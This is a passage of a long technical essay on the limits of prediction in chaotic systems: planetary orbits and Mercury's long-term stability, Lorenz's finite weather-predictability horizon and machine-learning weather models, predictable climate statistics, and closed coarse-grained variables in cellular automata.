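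Two models with similar Lyapunov times can thus differ at least fourfold in how long they stay stable. The fastest-growing error may hardly affect the variable we want to forecast, as with the rotating variable in the example from Cecconi and colleagues, so one Lyapunov time does not set the prediction horizon of every variable in a system.

The mechanism also operates outside the Solar System. *Eccentricities and inclinations are decoupled in super-Earth systems* (Kuhn, Petit and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of hundreds of compact systems, most with four planets of about 3.3 Earth masses each, and tracks the total inclination action and the total eccentricity action separately. In stable systems, each total typically varied by less than 1%, whereas free exchange between the two would have produced variations of about 17% of their combined size. These systems have no giant planets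 to force the eccentricities, so both totals were nearly constant. This near-conservation weakened a little as the orbits became more chaotic and broke down only when a system became fully unstable.

### What a forecaster loses and keeps

A planet's position along its orbit becomes unpredictable first. A slightly larger orbit takes longer to complete, so even without chaos an error in the orbit's size causes a steadily growing error in position. An error of one part in 100 million in the size of Mercury's orbit puts the planet more than 20,000 kilometres out of place after about a thousand years, by the formula in Hippke's (2026) *Mean-element Parareal*. Chaos then makes the orbits themselves uncertain. Hippke notes that two simulations that differ only in rounding error lose all resemblance within about 100 million years, and Kuhn and colleagues put the limit of accurate prediction at about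 60 million.

The detailed shapes and orientations of the orbits become unpredictable on a similar timescale. *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) reports that the differences between the orbital precession rates of Earth and Mars, g₄ − g₃ and s₄ − s₃, behave chaotically over 50 million years.

The sizes of the orbits stay predictable for far longer. A forecaster can't predict where Earth will be on its orbit 200 million years from now, but can predict roughly how long each orbit will take. The quasi-integrals also change slowly, and they limit how much the eccentricities and inclinations can change. Some long-run statistics are reliable too. Hippke ran two sets of 16 simulations over a billion years, using different numerical methods, and found no significant difference in Mercury's highest eccentricities or in the average turning rates of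 the inner orbits. With only 16 runs in each set, the comparison could have missed small differences.

Only the odds of Mercury's survival are predictable. According to *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025), moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether it stays stable for 5 billion years or is ejected from the Solar System. In *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) combined 9,601 simulations and found that the logarithm of the frequency of instability rises linearly between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now. Most of the 1% chance of instability therefore falls near the end of that period.

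### What ends the predictability

The quasi-integrals drift because weaker resonances change them. The strongest of these are nearly twenty times narrower than the strongest resonances in the system, and most of them involve frequencies that belong mainly to Saturn and Uranus. Nearby solutions separate exponentially for about the first 100 million years. After that, the spread in each quasi-integral grows much more slowly, as in diffusion.

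If the drift goes far enough, the rate at which the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns can fall to Jupiter's rate, g₅, which is about 4.26 arcseconds per year. Jupiter's pull then builds up Mercury's eccentricity until the orbit becomes unstable. How long this takes depends on the speed of the drift and the starting distance from this resonance. General relativity adds 0.43 arcseconds per year to Mercury's rate, which keeps it further from Jupiter's.

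Passing stars can cut this process short. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimate that about 19 stars per million years come within one parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun. Nearly all are harmless, and the outcome depends mostly on the single strongest encounter. They therefore ran 2,000 simulations, each with an encounter so strong that the Solar System has only a 5% chance of having one in the next 5 billion years. The Solar System lost at least one planet in about 11.3% of these simulations. Multiplying the two percentages gives a risk of 0.56%, compared with 0.8–1% from the planets' own chaos.

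The risk from stars is also spread almost evenly over time, so it exceeds the risk from internal chaos for the next 4 to 4.5 billion years. The risk from stars may be somewhat higher than 0.56%, because Kaib and Raymond's main program uses a coordinate system that produces too few instabilities, according to *Democratic heliocentric coordinates underestimate the rate of instabilities in long-term integrations* (Rein, Dey and Tamayo, 2026). However, when Kaib and Raymond repeated one set of strong encounters with another program, the rates were similar.

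Passing stars can also change the motion of the outer planets, which the quasi-integrals assume stays as it is now. In simulations without stars, g₅ differed between runs by only about 0.00005 arcseconds per year after 5 billion years. With stars, the spread was about a thousand times larger. Uranus and Neptune are especially sensitive because Neptune's year is now 1.96 times as long as Uranus's, close to a resonance at exactly 2. Of the simulated systems in which an encounter shifted the ratio to about 2.00, 58% lost a planet.

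The outer planets' orbits may not stay regular at the end of the Sun's life, either. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) argues that the Sun will shed its mass unevenly and that, if the bursts are large enough, the giant planets' orbits will start to become unstable while the Sun is still losing mass. The usual view is that the giant planets would survive the mass loss and that passing stars would scatter them only tens of billions of years later.

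## The atmosphere: unpredictable weather, predictable climate statistics

Wind and air pressure are averages over enormous numbers of molecules, like the pressure of gas in a box, but they are chaotic. Small differences between two large-scale weather patterns double in about a day. Individual weather patterns become unpredictable within weeks, but the climate, meaning the statistics of weather over decades, stays predictable for much longer.

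### Ordinary chaos and a finite horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described two different limits on weather forecasts. The first comes from a model he published in 1963 of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz.

Here x describes how fast and in which direction the fluid overturns, y and z describe how temperature varies within it, and r is the strength of the heating. With σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, the fluid reverses direction at irregular intervals and small errors grow exponentially. In ordinary chaos like this, better data always extend the forecast a little, so there is no upper limit on how far ahead it can reach.

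The second limit is stricter. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In these fluids, errors in small eddies spoil the forecast of slightly larger eddies, which spoil still larger ones. To see how long this takes, suppose that the energy in eddies of wavenumber k (2π divided by their size) is E(k) = Ak^(−n). As *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) explains, Lorenz took the time for an error to pass between one scale and the next to be proportional to the eddies' turnover time,

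τ(k) = A^(−1/2) k^((n−3)/2).

In three-dimensional turbulence n is about 5/3, so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the eddies therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest eddies, takes a time τ₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

T = τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ₀.

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite. If τ₀ is five days, the limit is about 13.5 days. A forecaster with perfect data on every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size could predict 99% of the way to that limit. Data a thousand times finer would add only about three hours.

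The same result follows if small errors grow faster than large ones. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) considers a relative growth rate of aδ^(−β), where δ is the size of the error and a and β are positive. An error then grows from practically zero to Δ in the finite time Δ^β/(aβ).

In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, and better data would again extend the forecast. But the smallest eddies set the Lyapunov time, so each tenfold improvement in the data would add only seconds.

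Lorenz's argument is an estimate rather than a proof. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* describes whether the Navier–Stokes equations have a finite horizon as an open problem worthy of a Millennium Prize. The conclusion also depends on n. If n is 3, every step takes equally long and the sum has no limit. In the atmosphere, n is close to 3 at scales above about 400 kilometres and close to 5/3 below, so the finite limit has to come from the smaller scales. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many small motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

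### How far ahead the limit lies

Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guaranteeing that predictability is eventually lost doesn't show how quickly this happens. Lorenz (1982) explained that most estimates come from running a model from two similar starting states and watching the runs diverge. The familiar figure of two weeks goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used a model in which errors doubled every five days.

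Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three physical stages by which a tiny error spreads in modern models. Errors first grow extremely fast in storm clouds, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours two almost identical simulations have unrelated clouds. Waves and outflowing air then carry the differences away from the storms. Finally, the differences grow through the large-scale weather patterns until, after about two weeks, even the planet-wide patterns no longer match.

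Selz and Craig tested for a limit to predictability with ICON, a physics-based weather model, by reducing the starting errors step by step from today's level to a thousandth of it. As in ordinary chaos, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the errors reached about a tenth of today's level. Further reductions lengthened it less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as lost when the spread between simulations reached a quarter of its final level, and a higher threshold would give a longer horizon. In other simulations, the limit was about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

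Today's forecasts can still improve before they reach this limit, because their starting errors are large and lie mostly in the large-scale patterns. In Durran and Gingrich's (2014) simulations of two winter storms, the largest starting errors were also at the longest wavelengths. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows, in a toy atmosphere with fast small scales and slow large ones, that the horizon no longer depends on the Lyapunov exponent when errors are this large.

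### Forecast models without a butterfly effect

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on roughly 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On many common measures, these networks now forecast better than the best physics-based models while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. But their training data are too coarse to show individual storm clouds, so it is unclear whether errors grow in the networks as they do in the atmosphere.

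In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared the neural network Pangu-Weather with ICON. With each model, they ran five three-day forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 and measured the variance of the high-altitude wind among the forecasts. When the starting differences matched today's measurement uncertainty, the two models behaved similarly. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, the variance in the most detailed version of ICON grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended about 100,000 times too small. The test covered only one date, partly because the detailed ICON simulations took 1.3 million processor-hours, compared with 16 for each Pangu-Weather experiment.

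Selz and Craig (2026) tested six neural networks of very different designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect correctly. For some, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the forecast horizon kept lengthening as the starting errors shrank, as if the atmosphere had no predictability limit. Others, such as GraphCast, showed fast early error growth, but numerical noise caused it. Two of these lost the fast growth completely when Selz and Craig ran them on CPUs instead of GPUs.

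In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four models that generate a range of possible forecasts, again starting on 26 June 2021. Errors moved to larger scales in all four, but they conclude that the models do not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well. The evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three models started with their small-scale spread already near its maximum, which left little room for growth.

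Selz and Craig think the training data are to blame. Reanalysis differs from the true state of the atmosphere by far more than a butterfly-sized error, so a network can't learn from it how such errors grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the data, but for leaving out small, fast motions. They tested this in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones and no measurement errors. Networks trained on all the variables at short time steps showed fast, butterfly-like error growth, while networks of the same design trained only on the slow variables, at longer steps, did not. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the slow-variable networks was about eight times smaller, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times better.

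This helps explain why the networks forecast so well. They learn the average effect of the small scales on the large ones, without simulating small-scale details that would be wrong and would degrade the rest of the forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues see the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour time steps forecasts skilfully for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, the errors grow more like those in ICON, but the skill lasts only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version runs 24 times per forecast day, so accumulated model errors may explain part of the drop.

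### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

The networks may also be right, and small-scale errors may matter less for large-scale weather than Lorenz thought. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue for this view. For 732 starting times in 2020, they made a forecast with GraphCast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. Repeating this many times for each start reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they optimised the start over 32 days, and the forecasts then stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

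GraphCast's grid points were about 100 kilometres apart, too far to represent individual storm clouds. Vonich and Hakim argue that if cloud-scale errors always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state in such a model should follow the real weather for a month.

The method requires data on the weather it is predicting, so it can't produce real forecasts. It also adjusts about 10.8 million numbers in the starting state, and in a chaotic model small adjustments can change the weather weeks later. The adjusted state may therefore improve the forecast by compensating for GraphCast's faults instead of by being more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. On the other hand, the number of adjusted values was only 1.6% of the number of weather values they had to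 match over 32 days.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), tests this explanation. For 36 dates, they kept the starting state fixed and made small corrections to GraphCast itself. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers cut the ten-day error by 86%, the same improvement as before. A better match with the weather therefore doesn't show that the starting state was the problem.

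They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's average error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule. Much of the original improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast, and Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result. The physics-based simulations remain the better evidence on the limit, although they too are only models, and nobody can check them by rerunning the real atmosphere.

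### Why climate averages can still be forecast

Friction and the loss of heat to space make the atmosphere dissipative, which means that a spread of possible states contracts towards a smaller set. Such a set is an attractor if the dynamics map it onto itself, all nearby states approach it, and no smaller part of it has both properties. The 1963 model has an attractor shaped roughly like a pair of butterfly wings. Two simulations of that model soon differ in which way the fluid is turning, but z averages about 23.5 in both over a long run.

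Werndl describes the probability of a region of an attractor as the share of time that the system spends in or near it over the long run. If almost every starting state gives the same shares, a forecaster can predict the statistics without knowing the starting state. Chaos can help, because mixing eventually makes today's weather irrelevant to the climate forecast.

The atmosphere is thus predictable at the large scale and unpredictable in detail, a combination that Werndl does not accept as the defining feature of chaos. The hard-sphere gas and the planets of the previous sections are chaotic, but a theorem by Joseph Liouville implies that they cannot have attractors, because their dynamics preserve the volume of any set of possible states. In the atmosphere, dissipation draws the states together, and it would do so even without chaos. For example, a pendulum with friction is not chaotic,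 but it always comes to rest, however it started.

The existence of an attractor doesn't make the averages easy to calculate or keep them the same when conditions change. For the Earth's temperature, conservation of energy helps with both problems. The Earth absorbs sunlight at an average rate of S(1 − α)/4 per square metre, where S is 1,361 watts per square metre and α, the share of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.3. In a steady climate it must radiate the same amount, about 238 watts per square metre. Setting this equal to σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant rather than the parameter in Lorenz's model, gives an effective temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 °C warmer because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat it radiates, and most of the radiation that escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

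Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the outgoing radiation by nearly 4 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until the balance returns. Without any amplifying effects, this would take a little over 1 °C of warming. Additional water vapour, melting ice and changes in clouds raise that figure, probably to between 2.5 and 4 °C. The range is wide mainly because the response of clouds is hard to calculate, not because the weather is chaotic. The seasons are predictable for a similar reason. July in Chicago will be warmer than January because it gets more sunlight, whatever storms pass through.

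Ocean temperatures change much more slowly than the weather because water stores so much heat. The top 2.5 metres of the ocean can hold as much heat as all the air above it. An imbalance of one watt per square metre would need about nine years to warm the top 70 metres by 1 °C, even if no heat escaped to the deeper water. Ocean temperatures shift the odds of rain or heat for whole seasons, so forecasters can predict the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. Some slow changes in the atmosphere are also easier to predict than daily weather. *Energetics, skeletal dynamics and long-term predictions in Kolmogorov-Lorenz systems* (2007) notes that shifts between atmospheric states become much more predictable when forecasters look at variations lasting 10 to 100 days.

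### Where the statistics fail

A system can have more than one attractor, and then its long-run statistics depend on where it starts. This happens in Lorenz's 1963 model if r is 24.5 instead of 28. From some starting states the fluid settles into steady rotation in one direction, while from others it keeps reversing forever. The Earth may have a similar choice. An ice-covered planet that reflected 60% of its sunlight would have an effective temperature of only about −52 °C, cold enough to keep the ice, so the same Sun could support both a frozen Earth and the present one. Geological evidence suggests that the Earth did freeze over almost completely about 700 million years ago. (Brain activity can also have several stable regimes.)

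Changing conditions can also destroy an attractor, and the system then moves to another one. Climate scientists call the threshold for such a change a tipping point. In Lorenz's model, steady rotation becomes unstable when r rises above about 24.7, and the fluid begins to reverse direction irregularly. A possible example in the real climate is the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, which fresh water from melting ice could weaken or shut down. Statistics from before the threshold don't describe the climate after it, and estimates of where the threshold lies differ between climate models. Restoring the earlier conditions may not bring the old state back, because the new one can remain stable under them.

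Rare extremes are hard to forecast even if the attractor stays the same, because a short record contains so few of them. Forty years of data give a good estimate of the average July temperature but have only about a one-in-three chance of including even one once-a-century heatwave. Networks trained on such data predict unprecedented extremes poorly, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out. They also warn about networks that imitate the climate over decades, because simple data-driven models that leave out some of the system's variables can fail to reproduce its response when outside conditions change. A network that matches today's statistics may therefore still be wrong about a warmer climate.

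## Cellular automata: searching for variables with their own laws

In a cellular automaton, a simple model made of coloured cells, researchers can try every possible summary of a small block of cells to see which ones are closed, which climate scientists can't do for the atmosphere. The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, is a single row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number, written in binary, lists its eight outcomes. Under rule 128, for example, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

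Errors in such a row can't be arbitrarily small, since each cell is either the right colour or the wrong one. Under many of the rules, though, changing one cell affects an ever wider stretch of the row, which is the closest counterpart to chaos.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes: those that settle into a steady state, those that produce periodic or nested patterns, those that look random, and those that produce localised structures that move and interact. He proposed that most automata in the last two classes are computationally irreducible, which means that no method can find their state after a million steps much faster than running all million steps. Unlike chaos, irreducibility limits prediction even when the initial state is known exactly, because the forecast takes so much computation.

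Rule 128 is easy to shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps only if all the cells within t places of it were black at the start. Rule 150 makes a cell black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. It also has a shortcut, although a change in one cell spreads without limit. When t is a power of two, such as 1,024, a cell's colour after t steps depends only on the starting colours of that cell and the cells t places to its left and right. A system can therefore be very sensitive to errors without being irreducible.

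Wolfram based his proposal on numerical experiments, and irreducibility is hard to prove or even define precisely. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore use undecidability instead. A system is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Rule 110 is undecidable because it can perform any computation, given a suitable starting row.

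Wolfram argued that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that physicists rarely want the complete state. They looked for coarse-grained variables that remain predictable even when the full system is irreducible.

### Testing a variable for closure

Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells. A projection P then assigns a single colour to each possible block, which turns the row into a shorter, coarser one. If A is the original rule, P gives a closed description when there is a coarse rule B such that

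P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

Running A for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running B for one step. Because influences travel at most one cell per step, a block's contents after N steps depend only on the starting contents of that block and the two beside it. A computer can therefore check every possible combination of contents for the three blocks.

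Under rule 128, each cell is black (B) or white (W). With blocks of two cells, three neighbouring blocks contain cells 1 to 6, and the middle block is cells 3 and 4. After two steps, cell 3 is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black, and cell 4 is black only if cells 2 to 6 were all black.

Suppose P maps BB to black and the other three blocks to white. After two steps, the middle block is BB only if all six cells were black, which means all three blocks were BB. A coarse cell therefore stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This is rule 128 again, so the description is closed.

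Now suppose that P maps only WW to white and everything else to black, so that the coarse colour records whether a block contains any black cell. Compare two starting rows, leaving out the end cells at each step because their new colours depend on cells outside the three blocks:

(BB, BB, BW): BBBBBW → BBBW → BW, which projects to black.

(BW, BB, BW): BWBBBW → WWBW → WW, which projects to white.

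Both rows start as black, black, black in the coarse description, but their middle cells end up different. No coarse rule can give both results, so this description is not closed.

The usual remedy is to track more variables, which here means distinguishing more kinds of block. But keeping WW separate and splitting the other three kinds into two groups also fails, however they are split. Predicting whether a block of two contains any black cell therefore requires tracking all four kinds, so the coarse-graining doesn't reduce the amount of information to track.

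### Results for the 256 rules

A block of N cells has 2^N possible states, so there are 2^(2^N) ways to project those states onto two colours. That is 65,536 for blocks of four cells and about 4.3 billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour projection for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a method that allows more colours. It starts by giving each block state its own colour, merges two of the colours, and then makes whatever further mergers closure requires. The attempt fails if all the states end up with one colour.

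Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules with these methods. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 belongs to Wolfram's class of periodic or nested patterns, so complicated behaviour doesn't explain all of the failures. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they lacked the computing power to find the right projections.

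*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a faster search, which assigns a colour to one kind of block at a time and checks for contradictions as it goes. A contradiction like the one above rules out every projection that shares the same assignments. The search could therefore cover blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, although there are about 3.4 × 10^38 projections for blocks of seven. It was limited to coarse rules that are themselves elementary, and it found none for 20 rules, namely the same 16 and four others that presumably need larger blocks. Whether the 16 can be coarse-grained remained an open question. *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) also reports that the proportion of rules with a coarse-grained version rises strongly with block size.

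Closed descriptions are surprisingly common. With blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained about a third of the elementary rules, whereas only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules had a closed two-colour description. They attribute the difference to the regularity of the rule for blocks. For blocks of four, a full table of that rule takes 16,384 bits, but it can be generated from the 8 bits of the original rule and the instruction to run it four times. They conjecture that this regularity makes a closed description almost certain to exist at large enough scales, but their evidence is numerical.

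### Irrelevant and relevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse description can leave out. One is irrelevant detail, which soon stops affecting the system. Rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns, has two pairs of six-cell blocks whose differences disappear after a few steps. Merging each pair leaves 62 kinds of block instead of 64. The coarse rule still covers all the long-run behaviour, so it is as complicated as the original.

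Microscopic detail is relevant if it keeps affecting the system but not the coarse variable. If P maps three black cells to black and every other block of three to white, rule 146 becomes rule 128. Replacing one block that maps to white with another can change a growing part of the row, but it never changes the forecast for the solid black blocks. Runs of these blocks shrink from their edges, and no new ones form. Rule 128 is therefore a simple law for large black patches that leaves out the irregular pattern around them.

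In a chaotic system, small differences don't die out, so a useful coarse variable usually has to leave out relevant detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example of a system with two chaotic attractors, where a coarse variable can record which attractor the system is on and ignore its position on it.

In Rule 184, the right variable depends on scale. The rule is a simple traffic model in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. With blocks of two cells, the number of cars in each block is a closed variable. With larger blocks, the arrangement of the cars also matters. According to a formula that Israeli and Goldenfeld fitted to their results, blocks of ten need 21 coarse states, which is more than the 11 possible numbers of cars but far fewer than the 1,024 possible arrangements.

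### Closed but trivial descriptions

Researchers exclude projections that give every block the same colour, but some other descriptions that pass the closure test also carry almost no information, including the main result for rule 110.

Israeli and Goldenfeld removed some irrelevant detail from rule 110. Using blocks of twelve cells, they eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, but the resulting rule is still as complex as rule 110. The only predictable description of rule 110 they found was rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. This description relies on the pattern WBWBW, which rule 110 can never produce and which can therefore appear only in the starting row. If P maps this pattern to black and every other block of five to white, the coarse row is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is always right, but it predicts only that one pattern will not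 appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this makes rule 110 predictable only in a trivial respect.

Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, say that coarse-graining makes rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable" and compare this with the gas law, which holds even though the molecules move chaotically. The comparison is too generous because the gas law gives different pressures for rooms at different temperatures, while rule 0 gives the same forecast for every starting row.

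A better example is Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can also perform any computation. Its design leaves part of the rule table free. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in that part so that cells there keep their colour, and found a four-colour description in which no coarse cell ever changes. This description records where three types of lasting structure are and leaves out the more complicated activity. An undecidable system can therefore have a predictable variable whose value depends on the starting row, at least with a suitable choice for the free part of the rule.

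Many of the known coarse-grainings are trivial. Song and Grochow list 56 that appear only with blocks of five or six. Of these, 32 lead to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255, and show only that some block never appears. Another 12 lead to rule 204, under which every cell keeps its colour, so the coarse row preserves information about the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld's conjecture has the same problem, since part of their evidence comes from counting automata with missing patterns. In another experiment, they required P to map half of the states to each colour, which rules out coarse-grainings that rely on missing patterns, and highly regular rules still usually had a closed description. However, they generated those rules artificially instead of deriving them from the blocks of real automata.

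Rosas and colleagues show the difference with two conserved quantities. The cells form a ring, and the variable is whether the number of black cells is odd or even. Under rule 150, each cell influences three cells at the next step, so an odd total stays odd and an even total stays even. Under rule 60, a cell becomes black if exactly one of itself and a particular neighbour is black. Each cell therefore influences two cells, so the total is even after one step, whatever it was before. Both variables are perfectly predictable from then on, but only the one for rule 150 carries information about the starting row.

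Even that variable is of little use to a forecaster with imperfect measurements. If the ring has 1,000 cells and the forecaster has a 1% chance of misreading each one, the measured total is as likely to have the wrong parity as the right one. By contrast, small errors in measuring the energy of a gas's molecules cause only a small error in the total energy. A conserved quantity helps a forecaster only if approximate measurements are enough to determine it.

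Systems that change continuously have a similar problem. A coarse variable c is closed when all microstates with the same value of c have the same rate of change of c. Acharya (2007), in *On the choice of coarse variables for dynamics*, derives an equation for finding such variables and notes that it lets the researcher choose almost any law for c in advance. For example, we could require c to rise by exactly one every second. Over a limited stretch of time, the number of seconds since the system passed some reference state satisfies this law, but measuring it requires tracing the microstate backwards. Acharya concludes that choosing coarse variables requires physical guidance.

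### Starting from what an observer can measure

Shalizi and Moore avoid many of these useless variables by starting from an observer's measurements. They group possible histories of measurements into causal states, putting two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. The causal state keeps everything in the past measurements that helps with prediction and discards the rest. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it was exposed to before, but a forecaster who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history.

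For a given set of measurements, there is only one coarsest set of states that predicts as well as possible. The observer's interests determine which measurements to start from, and the dynamics then determine the states. Israeli and Goldenfeld reach a similar view of cellular automata. An automaton often has several closed descriptions, and the observer can choose among them, but the dynamics determine which ones exist.

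Shalizi and Moore also propose judging a set of variables by the share of the information in its present state that helps to predict its future. They apply this measure to a cubic centimetre of argon that exchanges heat with its surroundings, so that its energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them (87%) still help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of them still help to predict the microstate after a nanosecond. They say that a coarse variable emerges from a finer one if its share is higher. A high share is not enough to make a variable useful, though, since the parity of a ring under rule 150 scores 100% but gives only one bit of information about the ring.

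Rosas and colleagues use causal states to distinguish three kinds of closure. Informational closure means that the microscopic history doesn't improve forecasts of the variable. Causal closure means that the variable's own history reflects every microscopic difference that affects its future. They prove that the two are equivalent. Computational closure is weaker for variables computed from the present microstate. It requires only that the variable's causal states be a coarser version of the system's causal states, so some microscopic detail may still improve the forecast.

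Constant variables and pure noise each have only one causal state, so Rosas and colleagues count a closed variable as non-trivial only if it has more than one. They also count two variables that are copies of each other as one variable.

A closed variable can depend on the state of the whole system instead of averaging over neighbouring parts. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons. The signal reaching each neuron depends only on how closely the network's current state matches each stored pattern. If 1,000 neurons store five patterns, five numbers measuring these matches are enough to calculate the probabilities of their own values at the next step.

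### When symmetry gives closure

Rosas and colleagues also report that the energy of an Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, is closed. The model consists of many small magnets, called spins, that point up or down and flip at random with probabilities that depend on the change in energy. But they assume that exchanging any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true if every spin interacts equally with every other, as in the Curie–Weiss version, but not in the usual Ising model, where spins interact only with their neighbours, so the result fails there.

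For example, suppose the energy of a ring of spins increases with the number of neighbouring pairs that point in opposite directions. Two isolated down spins in a ring of up spins create four such pairs, and flipping either spin back up removes two. Two long runs of down spins also create four such pairs, but no single flip can remove any. The two states have the same energy but different chances of a lower energy at the next step, so the energy is not closed.

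*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) gives a general link between closed variables and symmetry. If exchanging certain parts of a system never changes the probabilities of what happens next, a variable that ignores only those exchanges is closed. This is why the number of balls in each urn is a closed variable in the Ehrenfest model, where all the balls behave alike.

### Learning closed variables from data

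In most real systems, researchers cannot check every microstate or find a convenient symmetry, and closure is only approximate. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures how far closure fails by the distance between the two sides of Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition. A forecaster needs less microscopic detail when this distance is smaller.

Several recent methods reduce this error by learning extra variables from simulations. The 2025 paper *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a detailed state into a few numbers. The researcher chooses the variables of interest, and the network learns the extra variables needed to predict them. Predicting the magnetisation requires extra variables in the Ising model but not in the Curie–Weiss model, as the symmetry argument suggests.

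Autoencoders usually learn by reproducing every particle in a fixed order, even when the order is meaningless because the particles are identical. The method in *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics* (2026) reproduces only the particles' distribution, so relabelling them doesn't affect the learned variables. For flow equations, *Variational learning of energy-stable macroscopic flow equations from microscopic laws* (2026) adds variables that have a definite microscopic meaning and are therefore easier to interpret than those an ordinary autoencoder learns.

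Researchers have also looked for closed variables in human behaviour. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) analyses records of learners using an adaptive teaching platform. The trained model recovered the learners' large-scale state and its typical direction of change, but captured only part of the size of some finer corrections.

Rosas and colleagues warn that causal states are difficult to estimate from data on large systems. A learned law may also hold only under the conditions that produced the data. The earlier failed description of rule 128, which records whether each block of two contains any black cell, is an example. In a random row with equal numbers of black and white cells, when three neighbouring blocks all contain a black cell, the middle block is white after two steps in 24 of 27 cases. A program trained on such rows could learn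 that a coarse cell with two black neighbours turns white, and it would be right 89% of the time. In a row with one long black stretch, the same law would be wrong almost everywhere inside the stretch.

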